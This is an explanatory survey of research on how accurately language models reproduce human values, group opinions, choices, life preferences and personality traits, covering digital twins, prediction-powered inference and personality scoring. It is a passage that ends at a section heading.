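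In a much larger comparison, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. They scored both on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and stimulation. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country did. In the models they compared before and after instruction tuning, tuning narrowed the range of answers and shifted the average. The direction of the shift depended on the developer, with Qwen models moving almost straight towards the human reference point and early Llama models moving away from it.

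The narrowing is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48 on the study's measure of spread, compared with 0.15 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for GPT-4.1. Comparing one model's repeated answers with a whole country's answers is also somewhat unfair. One person asked the same questions repeatedly would probably vary less than a country too. A model that always gives the same opinion could still accurately describe how people's opinions differ.

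Amidei and colleagues tested what sort of person a model describes when it has little information. They gave five older models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a person to fit each one. Of GPT-4o's invented people, 99% were white, 85% were agnostic and about 0.1% were conservative. The questionnaires were simulated to imitate a group of students who were 79% women, but women made up 26% of GPT-4o's people and 91% of GPT-3.5's. Personality scores reveal very little about race or religion, so the models had to make up those details, and they produced much the same person each time instead of drawing from a varied population.

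The model filled some of the gaps with stereotypes. When the researchers changed the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and impulsiveness, the share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89%.

### Too little variety, in the wrong places

Even when the request names a group, models tend to make its members too alike, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. They sorted answers into five categories, and in 100 attempts GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically gave answers from only three. When asked to speak as non-binary people, the models often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. Among the human participants, one said that either "he" or "they" was fine, and others wrote about who "qualifies" as non-binary. Making GPT-4's choice of words more random did not solve the problem, because its answers became nonsense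 before they were as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely answer. This seems only partly right. Pre-training usually penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If 70% of women write "yes" and 30% write "no", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 1.39 for one that gives it 0.99. Pre-training therefore rewards getting the proportions right. A model can still lose the differences between Black and white women if the text doesn't show which of them wrote it, and post-training can then narrow the differences that remain. One of the four models was a version of Llama tuned on examples with the moralising removed, and its answers were flat too, so safety training cannot be the whole cause.

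More variety would help only if it were added for the right groups. In this invented example, each column shows the percentage of a group that agrees with a statement.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Model 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Both models get the overall average right but are off by an average of 20 points per group. Model 1 leaves out the differences between groups. Model 2 has differences of the right size but assigns some of them to the wrong groups, so someone using it to choose which group to consult would go to the wrong people.

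da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measured these faults separately. They used up to 687 groups, each defined by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and asked models to answer as members of each group about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. The models included OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6 Terra. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of collecting the answers, the median score for accuracy was about 0.83. To measure structure, the researchers checked whether the pairs of groups that differed most in the survey also differed most in the model's answers. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match in the ranking and 0 no match, and the median was about 0.06.

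This result revises the older worry that models flatten differences between groups. Some models' answers varied between groups at least as much as the survey responses did, but rarely where the survey found differences. A model's claim about what people want on average can therefore be roughly right while its claims about how older and younger people differ are close to worthless. The questions covered only four topics, and models might do better on subjects where groups argue openly in print.

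### Expecting too much logic

Models also tend to predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. For example, many people would take a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $12, even though the gamble has a higher expected value ($6). Liu, Geng and colleagues asked models to predict what people had chosen in 9,831 problems of this kind. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that strategy, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what the people had done.

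Leaving out the reasoning did not help. GPT-4o's predictions were then much less rational, but their correlation with people's choices fell to 0.48.

In another test, the models inferred what someone liked from what that person had chosen. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with human inferences from the same choices. People also interpret each other as more rational than they are, so a model could have learned this mistake from their writing. Human judges who find a model's account of someone's motives convincing may share its error.

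Models can misread choices in other ways too. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a case in which people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. ChatGPT-4o concluded in every query that they preferred the first currency, although they may just have wanted the larger number.

Tests on newer models give a more complicated picture. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) used a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. If everyone else has worked that out, the best choice is 22, and repeating the reasoning leads to 0. In a 1995 experiment, nobody picked 0 and only 6% of people picked a number below 10.

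HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do, and often lost as a result. But the models were not perfectly rational themselves. None identified that with only two players, 0 cannot lose because the lower number always wins.

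More recent studies mostly measure what models choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal maximiser of expected payoff, compared with below 0.5 for ordinary conversational models and 0.14 for people. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference between models. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and people probably depart unusually far from maximising on these. It also did not test whether a model that maximises its own payoff expects other people to do the same, which would require repeating the prediction test of Liu, Geng and colleagues.

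Outside gambling, wording can easily sway models' choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium one when the request presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical matter. People react to such cues too, and one theory is that the cues make them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made the choices more humanlike. The study compared the models with a theory, not with people who took the same test, so it is stronger evidence that models respond inconsistently to context than that they respond differently from people.

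### Errors that more data can cure

More text reduces random error. If a model estimated the nurses' opinion of night shifts from 1,000 independent posts, its figure of 36% would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. With a million posts, the standard error would fall to about 0.05 points. But the 36% figure would still be 26 points too high, because the extra posts come from the same unrepresentative writers.

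Correcting that error requires a different kind of data, such as a survey that reaches nurses who never post, or a count of how often each group posts. Correcting misportrayal does too. Wang and colleagues expect it to persist in newer models trained on ordinary web text, but they don't claim this about a training set that links what people wrote to who they were. Collecting such a set would mean those people lose some privacy. If raters have rewarded a model for giving the majority's answer, adding more pre-training text won't help much either, and the developer would have to change the reward.

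Even survey data corrects only the errors it contains information about. When da Silva and colleagues trained models further on Mexican survey answers, the models' average for Mexico moved 0.038 closer to the real one on a scale from 0 to 1, but their overall score for representing groups within Mexico fell slightly, by 0.010. This is not very surprising, because the training answers came from national totals, which don't show how a young factory worker differs from a retired teacher. Other researchers have trained models on the answers of separate demographic and political groups, which at least supplies the missing information for groups large enough to survey.

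## How well text-trained models predict what people want

A model trained on unrepresentative text can still be right about preferences that most people share. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* by asking GPT-5.4 and nearly 3,000 Americans which of two lives they would rather have. GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choices did. But giving GPT-5.4 details about the individual barely improved its predictions, and tests of AI systems that simulate particular people have found a similar weakness.

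### Choosing between life stories

Each story described a whole life in three to five paragraphs, from childhood to cause of death. Mia, for example, grows up playing folk music in Tennessee, tours with her brothers, spends too much on cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers used 28 basic stories. They randomly varied the person's income, year of birth and age at death (from 60 to 90), and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or about good health. Because these details varied at random, the researchers could separate their effects from those of the rest of the story.

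In an online study in spring 2025, people chose one life from each of six pairs. Most came back about four weeks later for six more pairs, including one they had seen before. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair, which left 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. They weighted this sample to match American adults in age, gender, race, education and income. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs and was told to answer as an adult American. In one version it had to choose immediately, and in the other it could reason first. It answered before the researchers had published the human results, so it could not have learned them in training.

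Two people who saw the same pair of lives picked the same one 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4's choice matched a person's about 66% of the time when it chose directly (0.33) and about 68% when it reasoned first (0.36).

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because one stranger's choices are a poor guide to another's. A statistical model based on many people's choices is a harder comparison. The researchers' own regression, which used only the basic story, the randomised details and the order of the stories, explained 20% of the variation in people's choices, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45. Fitting the regression to the same choices it was explaining gave it an advantage, but a small one, because there were almost 30,000 choices and only a few dozen quantities to estimate. GPT-5.4 is therefore most useful where nobody has collected human answers.

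### Separating noise from disagreement

GPT-5.4 might have done well because its answers reflected what people want, or only because they were more consistent than people's answers. To separate these explanations, Abdel Haq and colleagues first measured how often people repeated their choices. When people saw a pair for the second time, only 74% chose the same life again, and the correlation between their two choices was 0.49.

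Suppose a person answers at random with probability r and otherwise chooses the life she prefers. Her two answers are related only if neither was random, which has probability (1 − r)². This is also the correlation between the answers. If the correlation is 0.49, then 1 − r is 0.70, so people behave as if they answered at random about 30% of the time. The same calculation gives 9% for GPT-5.4's direct choices and 6% for its reasoned ones.

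Random answers explain only part of the disagreement between people. If everyone had the same preferences, the correlation between two people would also be 0.49, but it was only 0.22. The researchers estimated from this gap that in an average pair, about 80% of people really prefer one life and 20% prefer the other. With random answers included, the observed split would be 71% to 29%.

The researchers then calculated how well a model would do if it always knew the majority's preference but answered at random as often as GPT-5.4. Its correlation with people's choices would be 0.38 for direct choices and 0.39 for reasoned choices. GPT-5.4 reached 86% and 92% of those maximums, respectively. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference in roughly 86 to 92% of pairs. Their equations assume that a model that fails to infer the preference picks a life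 at random, so it is still right half the time. This implies that GPT-5.4 sides with the majority in about 93 to 96% of pairs, before its own random answers are counted.

These estimates are very uncertain, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the 86% figure is compatible with anything from about 63% to 100%. The calculation also assumes that GPT-5.4 is equally likely to be wrong on every pair. The model could be wrong about many close pairs without much effect on the estimate, because siding with the minority when people split 51 to 49 hardly lowers the correlation. The result is therefore most convincing for choices on which people largely agree.

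The same equations imply that a perfect judge of the majority's preference would match a person's choice 71% of the time. Knowing that person's own preference perfectly would raise this to 85%, with the remaining errors all coming from the person's random answers. GPT-5.4 matches 66 to 68% of choices, close to the first limit. It would need information about how the person differs from the majority to get beyond 71%.

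### How much people value a longer life

A model can predict which life people prefer without predicting how much more they value it. To measure the value of each feature, the researchers estimated how strongly it affected choices and divided the result by the effect of income. This expresses every value in terms of income and removes the effect of random answers, which weaken all the estimates in the same proportion.

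The fixed parts of the 28 stories, such as family ties, career and hobbies, were valued first. A value of 0.5 means that a story's fixed parts add as much, relative to the average story, as about 65% more income. The values from GPT-5.4's direct choices rose one for one with people's (a slope of 1.00), and the two sets shared 84% of their variation. When the model reasoned first, the slope was 1.28 and the shared variation fell to 58%.

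The human data were precise enough to compare only two of the randomised features, longevity and hardship at work. GPT-5.4's direct choices put 44% more value on longevity than people did, and 32% less on avoiding hardship. If people would give up 10% of their income for some extra years of life, the model's choices imply giving up about 14%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both came close, so the lack of significance is only weak evidence that the model's values match people's.

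Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions of people's choices but made its valuations worse. With reasoning, the model's choices responded about twice as strongly to longevity as people's did, and slightly less strongly to income. Dividing the longevity response by the income response gives a value of longevity 126% above the human figure. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reasoning draws the model's attention to the most noticeable features of a story, while trade-offs between income and years of life may depend more on intuition. Reasoning may have improved the predictions despite worsening the valuations because a model that exaggerates a common preference can still pick the life that more people prefer.

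The researchers also tested older and smaller OpenAI models. The last two columns show how far each model's valuation was above or below people's.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Longevity | Avoiding hardship at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned | 0.36 | +126% | +75% |
| o3 | 0.36 | +42% | +76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | −31% | −31% |
| o4 mini | 0.30 | +21% | +65% |
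| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | −51% | −45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | −72% | +34% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, came closest to people's valuations but was among the worst at predicting their choices. With eight sets of answers, one or two may be close to the human figures by luck. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they have shown that at least one model's choices replicate human preferences for a range of features. But someone without human answers to compare with would not know which model that was, and would have to choose among valuations of longevity ranging from 72% too low to 126% too high.

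### Order, nationality and personal details

People slightly favoured whichever story came first, while GPT-5.4's direct choices favoured the second about five times as strongly. Since the researchers randomised the order, this bias should largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, but it could easily decide the choice in a single pair. In an early test with GPT-4o, swapping the two stories changed the probability of a choice by about 11 percentage points on average when the model was fairly certain, and by about 28 points when it was not.

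The participants all lived in the United States, so the results don't show that GPT-5.4 would do as well elsewhere. They were also choosing between fictional lives, so GPT-5.4 predicted what people said they would prefer, which is not always what they pursue. The researchers point out that people may say relationships matter more than income and then take the better-paid job.

Information about the individual made little difference to how well GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices. The model received each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then their answers to eight questions about attitudes closely related to the task, such as how important it was to them to live a long life. With both kinds of information, the correlation with people's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct choices but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones. The information changed GPT-5.4's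 choices considerably, but mostly did not bring them closer to those of the people described.

### Asking for the same value in two ways

The life-story experiment asked only for choices between two lives. A reliable estimate of what something is worth to a person should also stay consistent when the question takes another form. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model was given a description of someone's preferences and asked to put dollar values on flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

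In some questions, models estimated the most the person would pay for one item. In others, they saw two items with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change for the person to have no preference. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $200 for a plain room and up to $260 for one with a sea view. If the rooms cost $150 and $180, the traveller gains $50 from the first and $80 from the second, so the second price would have to rise by $30 for the traveller to have no preference. If the model's direct estimate of that change is $5, its answers are inconsistent.

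Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the average answers, so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. Five of the six models were inconsistent in all nine groups of questions, and Qwen 3.6 27B was inconsistent in four. The researchers then found the set of values that best fit each model's answers. The typical error of this fit was 2 to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45% for hotels.

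In 2 to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the model's answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite options. In those cases, a travel assistant that relied on one kind of question would book a different room from an assistant that relied on the other.

People are inconsistent too, and Ford and colleagues did not ask them the same questions, so the results don't show whether the models are less consistent than people. Nor do they show which of a model's answers is closer to what the person wants. The results are compatible with GPT-5.4's success on the life stories, since one kind of question may produce human-like values while another does not. But they make it risky to refer to "the model's estimate" of what people value without saying how it was obtained. Given the same stories, GPT-5.4 produced two very different valuations of longevity, depending only on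 whether it was told to reason first.

### Digital twins

A more ambitious use of LLMs is to simulate particular people. Researchers give a model a long record of someone's answers or an interview transcript, then ask it to answer new questions as that person. They call the result a digital twin. Companies already sell digital twins, and one start-up recently raised $100 million to develop them.

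Early results looked very good. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each, and reported that digital twins built from the interviews predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A second project, Twin-2K-500, used more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans and reported a similar figure, 88%.

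Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the people the twins were modelled on to 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that gave 6 when the person gave 5 would score 0.83.

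| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Giving a model hundreds of answers about a person's personality, reasoning and economic preferences improved its accuracy by only 0.014 compared with giving it no information about her. The correlation improved more, but at 0.20 it was still weak. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a model with extra training on the participants' earlier answers did no better overall than the best version of GPT-4.1, which reached a correlation of 0.23.

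The correlation between digital twins' answers and people's real answers can improve without the twins becoming more accurate, because twins can rank people correctly and still give the wrong figures. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people answer 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are each off by one point, as are twins that both answer 3, but only the first pair ranks the two people correctly.

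The early scores were high partly because people often give similar answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared the twins with a rule that uses no information about the individual and predicts each person's answer from other people's average answer to the same question. On the original Twin-2K-500 study's accuracy measure, the rule did 93% as well as people reproducing their own answers, and the twins did 89% as well. The rule also beat the LLM in the three other datasets examined. It has the advantage of using other people's answers to the same question, which a twin doesn't have. Still, a high accuracy score is not enough to show that a twin captures anything particular to the person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about personality questionnaires.

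### Why averages are easier to predict than individuals

Suppose nurses rate night shifts at 30 out of 100 on average, and one nurse rates them at 70. Part of the 40-point gap may come from her tendency to rate everything highly. Another part may be specific to night shifts, perhaps because she likes quiet wards or has a partner who works days. The rest is noise, and would change if she rated them again next month.

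Ahn and colleagues measured these parts with 49 questions that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice. Noise accounted for 39% of the variation in answers around each question's average, and people's general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6%. The remaining 55% was stable and specific to the combination of person and question. The twins recovered about a tenth of this last part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Most of what the twins missed was therefore stable, and someone could have learned it by asking the person.

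These differences matter much less for an average. If nurses' ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 1,000 randomly chosen nurses will usually be within two points of the average for all nurses, because high and low answers largely cancel out. To predict that average, a model has to learn that most nurses dislike night shifts, which it could do from text, but not which nurses are exceptions or why.

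A model's errors about individuals can cancel out in an average only if they point in different directions. If a model overestimates nearly everyone's enthusiasm for a new technology, its estimate of the average will also be too high. Across the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues tested, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations. They note that asking only ten people would give roughly the same error.

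More information about a person helps only if it is relevant to the question. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins did far better than usual at predicting people's support for particular policies. Knowing someone's politics helps a lot in predicting whether she supports a tax, but little in predicting whether she likes jazz. The LLM also seems to have missed useful information in the records. A simple regression that used the same records explained 15% of the variation around the averages, compared with 5% for the twins, although the regression, unlike the twins, could also learn from other people's answers to the same questions.

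In the 19 new studies, extra training on people's answers made the digital twins' answers almost as varied as people's. But the twins then captured only 1.7% of the variation in people's own stable views on each question, down from 4.3%. Most of the added variation did not match real differences between people, a mismatch that da Silva and colleagues also found when comparing groups.

### Correcting the model with a few human answers

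A small number of human answers can correct a model's average when it is wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Suppose a hospital group wants to know what share of its nurses would accept a new roster. An LLM predicts the answers of 10,000 nurses, and 62% of its predictions are "yes". The group also asks 200 other nurses, chosen at random. The model predicts that 60% of them will say yes, but only 52% do. Its predictions for these 200 nurses are 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all nurses is 62 − 8 = 54%.

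In general, the estimate is the model's average over the N unchecked cases, plus the average error over the n checked ones:

estimate = mean(Ŷ) + mean(Y − Ŷ)

Here Ŷ is the model's prediction and Y is the person's answer. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is

SE = √[Var(Ŷ)/N + Var(Y − Ŷ)/n]

Var is variance, a measure of spread. With 10,000 predictions, the first term is tiny. The second term depends on how often the model is wrong about particular nurses, even if its mistakes cancel out on average.

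If the model is wrong about 40 of the 200 nurses, wrongly predicting "yes" for 28 and "no" for 12, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. Using only the 200 human answers would give 3.5 points, so adding the model improves precision about as much as surveying 50 more nurses. If the model is instead wrong about 80 nurses, wrongly predicting "yes" for 48 and "no" for 32, the average error is still 8 points and the corrected estimate is still 54%. But the standard error rises to 4.5 points, so the hospital group would do better to use only the human answers. In this case, the correlation between predictions and answers is about 0.20, the same as Peng and colleagues found for digital twins.

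A later version of the method multiplies each prediction by a weight between 0 and 1, so that poor predictions count for less. With the ideal weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human answers alone. The predictions can reduce the variance by a fraction of at most ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers, n is the number of human answers, and N is the number of additional predictions without human answers. If ρ is 0.20 and N is much larger than n, the reduction is about 4%, so 200 human answers combined with the predictions give about the same precision as 208 human answers alone.

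Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested whether digital twins could replace some of the human participants in 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. They calculated the correlation between individual twins and their human counterparts separately from the effect of the experiment, so that reproducing the average difference between two groups would not raise it. In an experiment on how wording affects choices, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for people), but the correlation was 0.003, so they could not replace any missing participants. The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, while a study that had recruited 90% of its planned participants would need about 0.32 for twins to make up the rest.

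The researchers then turned to how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, a more favourable subject because a person's party is obviously relevant to it. GPT-5.4's average correlation was still only 0.22. No model could have reduced the variance by more than 7%, even with a well-chosen weight. In practice, the weight has to be chosen using the same small set of human answers, which often made the estimates less precise than those from human answers alone.

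Human answers were much better at correcting the models' averages. In the same study, using 115 human answers reduced GPT-4.1-mini's average distance from the human results from 47 points to 7. With Llama 4 Scout, the distance stayed near 30 points even after 500 answers. Wang and colleagues calculated the correction from one group of people and applied it to predictions about another. Llama 4 Scout's predictions for the two groups were very different, but nobody had asked the second group the questions, so there is no way to tell how much of this difference was real.

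The correction fails most seriously when the model's average error in the unchecked cases differs from its average error in the checked ones. Suppose the 200 checked nurses in the example all work days and the other 10,000 all work nights. If the model's predictions are 8 points too high for day nurses but 8 points too low for night nurses, 70% of the night nurses would accept the roster. The corrected estimate of 54% is further from the truth than the model's original 62%. The standard error would not reveal this mistake because it measures only chance variation.

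## Judging an individual's character from data

A few hundred human answers can correct a model's estimate of what nurses want on average, but a manager can't use them to judge whether one night nurse is honest. Psychologists have long tested how well software can judge people's character from what they write and say, and recent tests of LLMs show roughly how often such judgements are wrong.

### How a model scores personality

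Most of these tests use the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Honesty is not one of them. A rival list called HEXACO includes honesty-humility, but people's scores on it usually come from a questionnaire they fill in themselves, so a dishonest person could get a high score by lying.

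In zero-shot scoring, the simplest method, the model gets a text and an instruction but no examples of other people's texts and scores. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested this method by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 Facebook status updates of each of 1,000 users. The models read the updates in batches of 20 and rated each batch from 1 to 5 on each of the five traits. The researchers averaged the ratings over the ten batches, repeated the process three times and averaged again. In another version, the model predicts how the writer would answer a personality questionnaire, and the researchers score the predicted answers as they would score a person's.

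A researcher who has many people's texts and questionnaire scores can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on this data so that it learns how the people's words relate to their scores. Fine-tuning usually improves the results, but makes them weaker evidence of what a model can tell about a stranger from its general training.

An AI's score for a person's character comes without a reliable explanation. Peters and Matz could not tell whether GPT-4 relied on the same cues as a human reader would, and a manager who receives a low score for a night nurse cannot tell either.

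### What the scores are compared with

Nearly all of these studies compare the model's scores with people's own answers to a questionnaire. Self-reports cover feelings that nobody else sees, but some people know themselves poorly and others want to look good. A high correlation with self-reports shows that a model can predict how people describe themselves. If the nurse wrongly believes that she is scrupulous, a model that predicts self-reports perfectly will also rate her as scrupulous.

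Ratings by friends avoid that problem but have others. Friends see a person in only some settings, they chose her company, and they may not notice worries she hides. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) notes that self-ratings and other people's ratings agree only partly, to a degree that depends on how easy the trait is to observe. Where the two disagree, researchers have no obvious way to decide which is right.

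Later behaviour is closer to what the manager wants to know, but a single act depends heavily on circumstances. A nurse who never handles controlled drugs can't steal them, and one who wins a promotion may owe it to a friendly boss. Researchers have some evidence of this kind. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* describes a chatbot that asks people how they behaved in past situations. Zero-shot scores from these interviews helped somewhat to predict work-related outcomes, beyond what people's own questionnaire scores predicted, which suggests that the interview scores captured something the questionnaire had missed.

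### Facebook posts, diaries and interviews

The scores that Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer from Facebook posts correlated with self-reports at 0.29 on average, and at 0.22 to 0.33 for individual traits. GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the difference was not significant for any trait. These results are now mostly of historical interest, since both models are old and the posts date from 2007 to 2012.

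GPT-4's ratings contained a systematic error that the average does not show. Women rated themselves slightly more agreeable than men did, by about 0.15 standard deviations, judging from the published test statistics, but GPT-4 rated them about 0.9 standard deviations more agreeable. The correlations within each sex were similar, so the model ranked women against women about as well as men against men. But its scores would have biased any comparison between a woman and a man towards finding the woman more agreeable.

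The most encouraging result comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). It studied just over 160 people in two samples. One sample recorded whatever was on their minds, and the other kept video diaries. The diarists talked about their day for one minute every day for about two weeks, according to *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, which reused the diary sample. Seven commercial LLMs read each person's words and answered personality questions as that person would.

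Some models matched the self-reports better than others, and the average of all the models' scores matched them best. Wigler and colleagues report a correlation of 0.415 for the stream-of-thought sample. The scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health, which is evidence that they reflect more than how people fill in questionnaires. However, someone going through a bad fortnight may sound anxious in her diary and report more stress without being an anxious person in general.

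The University of Michigan press release *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* suggests that AI may understand people better than their close friends and family do, but it also states that the study did not test this. Wright and colleagues compared the study's correlations with typical figures from other research, including figures for how closely people's self-ratings match ratings by those who know them. They did not test whether accuracy varied with age, gender or race.

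Other researchers got much worse results. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, returned to the 555 interviews on which GPT-4o Mini had given consistent but mostly inaccurate scores. They tested four newer models, including GPT-5 Mini, on the 518 people with complete questionnaires. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the questionnaire scores on any trait was 0.25. For the statement "is outgoing, sociable", the correlation was negative for every model, so people the models rated as more outgoing tended to describe themselves as slightly less so.

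Yet the models agreed with one another fairly well. Under zero-shot scoring, their agreement on the five traits ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. So if a manager asks a second model about the nurse and gets the same answer, that is little evidence that the answer is true.

*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) compares zero-shot scoring with fine-tuning on the same interviews. GPT-5 mini's zero-shot scores correlated with self-reports at between −0.09 and 0.16. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness in its better run, though extraversion scores varied between runs and most methods predicted openness poorly. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues,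 2026) also reports that zero-shot scoring did worst and fine-tuning best on a large sample of written answers, although every method tested showed some validity.

### Why the results differ

Some texts reveal more about a person than others do. Chawota and colleagues found that questions designed to bring out a particular trait led to better scores than generic ones, because people's answers contained more information about that trait. The 555 interviews were about how people cope with stress, so the interviewers asked firefighters about frightening calls, for example, and other groups about their own difficult experiences. An account of a fire reveals a lot about how the speaker felt that night, but perhaps not much about whether she pays her bills on time. Wright and colleagues let participants talk about anything. What people choose to talk about may be more revealing, though nobody has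 tested this explanation on the same people.

The amount of text seems to matter less. Peters and Matz found that most correlations were near their peak well before the models had read all 200 updates. The interviews averaged almost 3,000 words.

Theediting of the transcripts does not explain the poor results. For the 2025 benchmark, the researchers removed punctuation and common words. Standard lists of common words include "I", "my" and "not", so "I was not angry with my sister" would become "angry sister". This should have made the task harder, but in the 2026 study GPT-5 mini did no better with transcripts in conversational form that included the interviewers' questions.

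The questionnaires also differed. Peters and Matz used one with 100 questions, while the interview studies used one with ten, two for each trait. A short questionnaire is noisier, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned model reached 0.72 against the same ten questions.

Averaging over several models probably improved Wright and colleagues' results. If seven models' scores each correlated at 0.35 with self-reports and at 0.6 with one another, their average would correlate at about 0.43 with self-reports, because mistakes that the models don't share largely cancel out.

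Chance may also have contributed. For a single trait, a correlation of 0.415 among 160 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.54, and neither of Wright and colleagues' samples was that large, so the difference between their result and the 0.29 from Facebook is less certain than it looks.

The success of fine-tuning on the interviews needs careful interpretation, because the participants came from five studies that asked different questions. Suppose half the participants are firefighters and their average conscientiousness is one standard deviation higher than that of the others. If a model learned only to recognise firefighters, its scores would have a correlation of about 0.45 with self-reports, even though it could not tell a careful firefighter from a careless one. Comparing the model's scores with self-reports within each group would show how much of its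 success came from recognising groups.

A model can learn what impression a text gives much better than it can learn how the author would describe herself. When Chawota and colleagues trained models to predict how people would evaluate the written answers themselves, the average correlation was 0.83. Wigler and colleagues, in what seems to be the same study, report 0.53 for a fine-tuned model's match with self-reports. Reading the text may therefore not be the hardest part of the task.

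Wigler and colleagues' own experiment is consistent with this. They had LLMs write life stories in character, based on the detailed personality profiles of 290 people, and then had other LLMs infer the profiles from the stories. In the main version, the inferred profiles correlated with the originals at 0.75. But the models writing the stories were told to express the profiles, and real people rarely write to display their personalities. The result shows that LLMs share ideas about how a conscientious person talks, but those ideas may not match how conscientious people actually talk.

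### What a correlation means for one person

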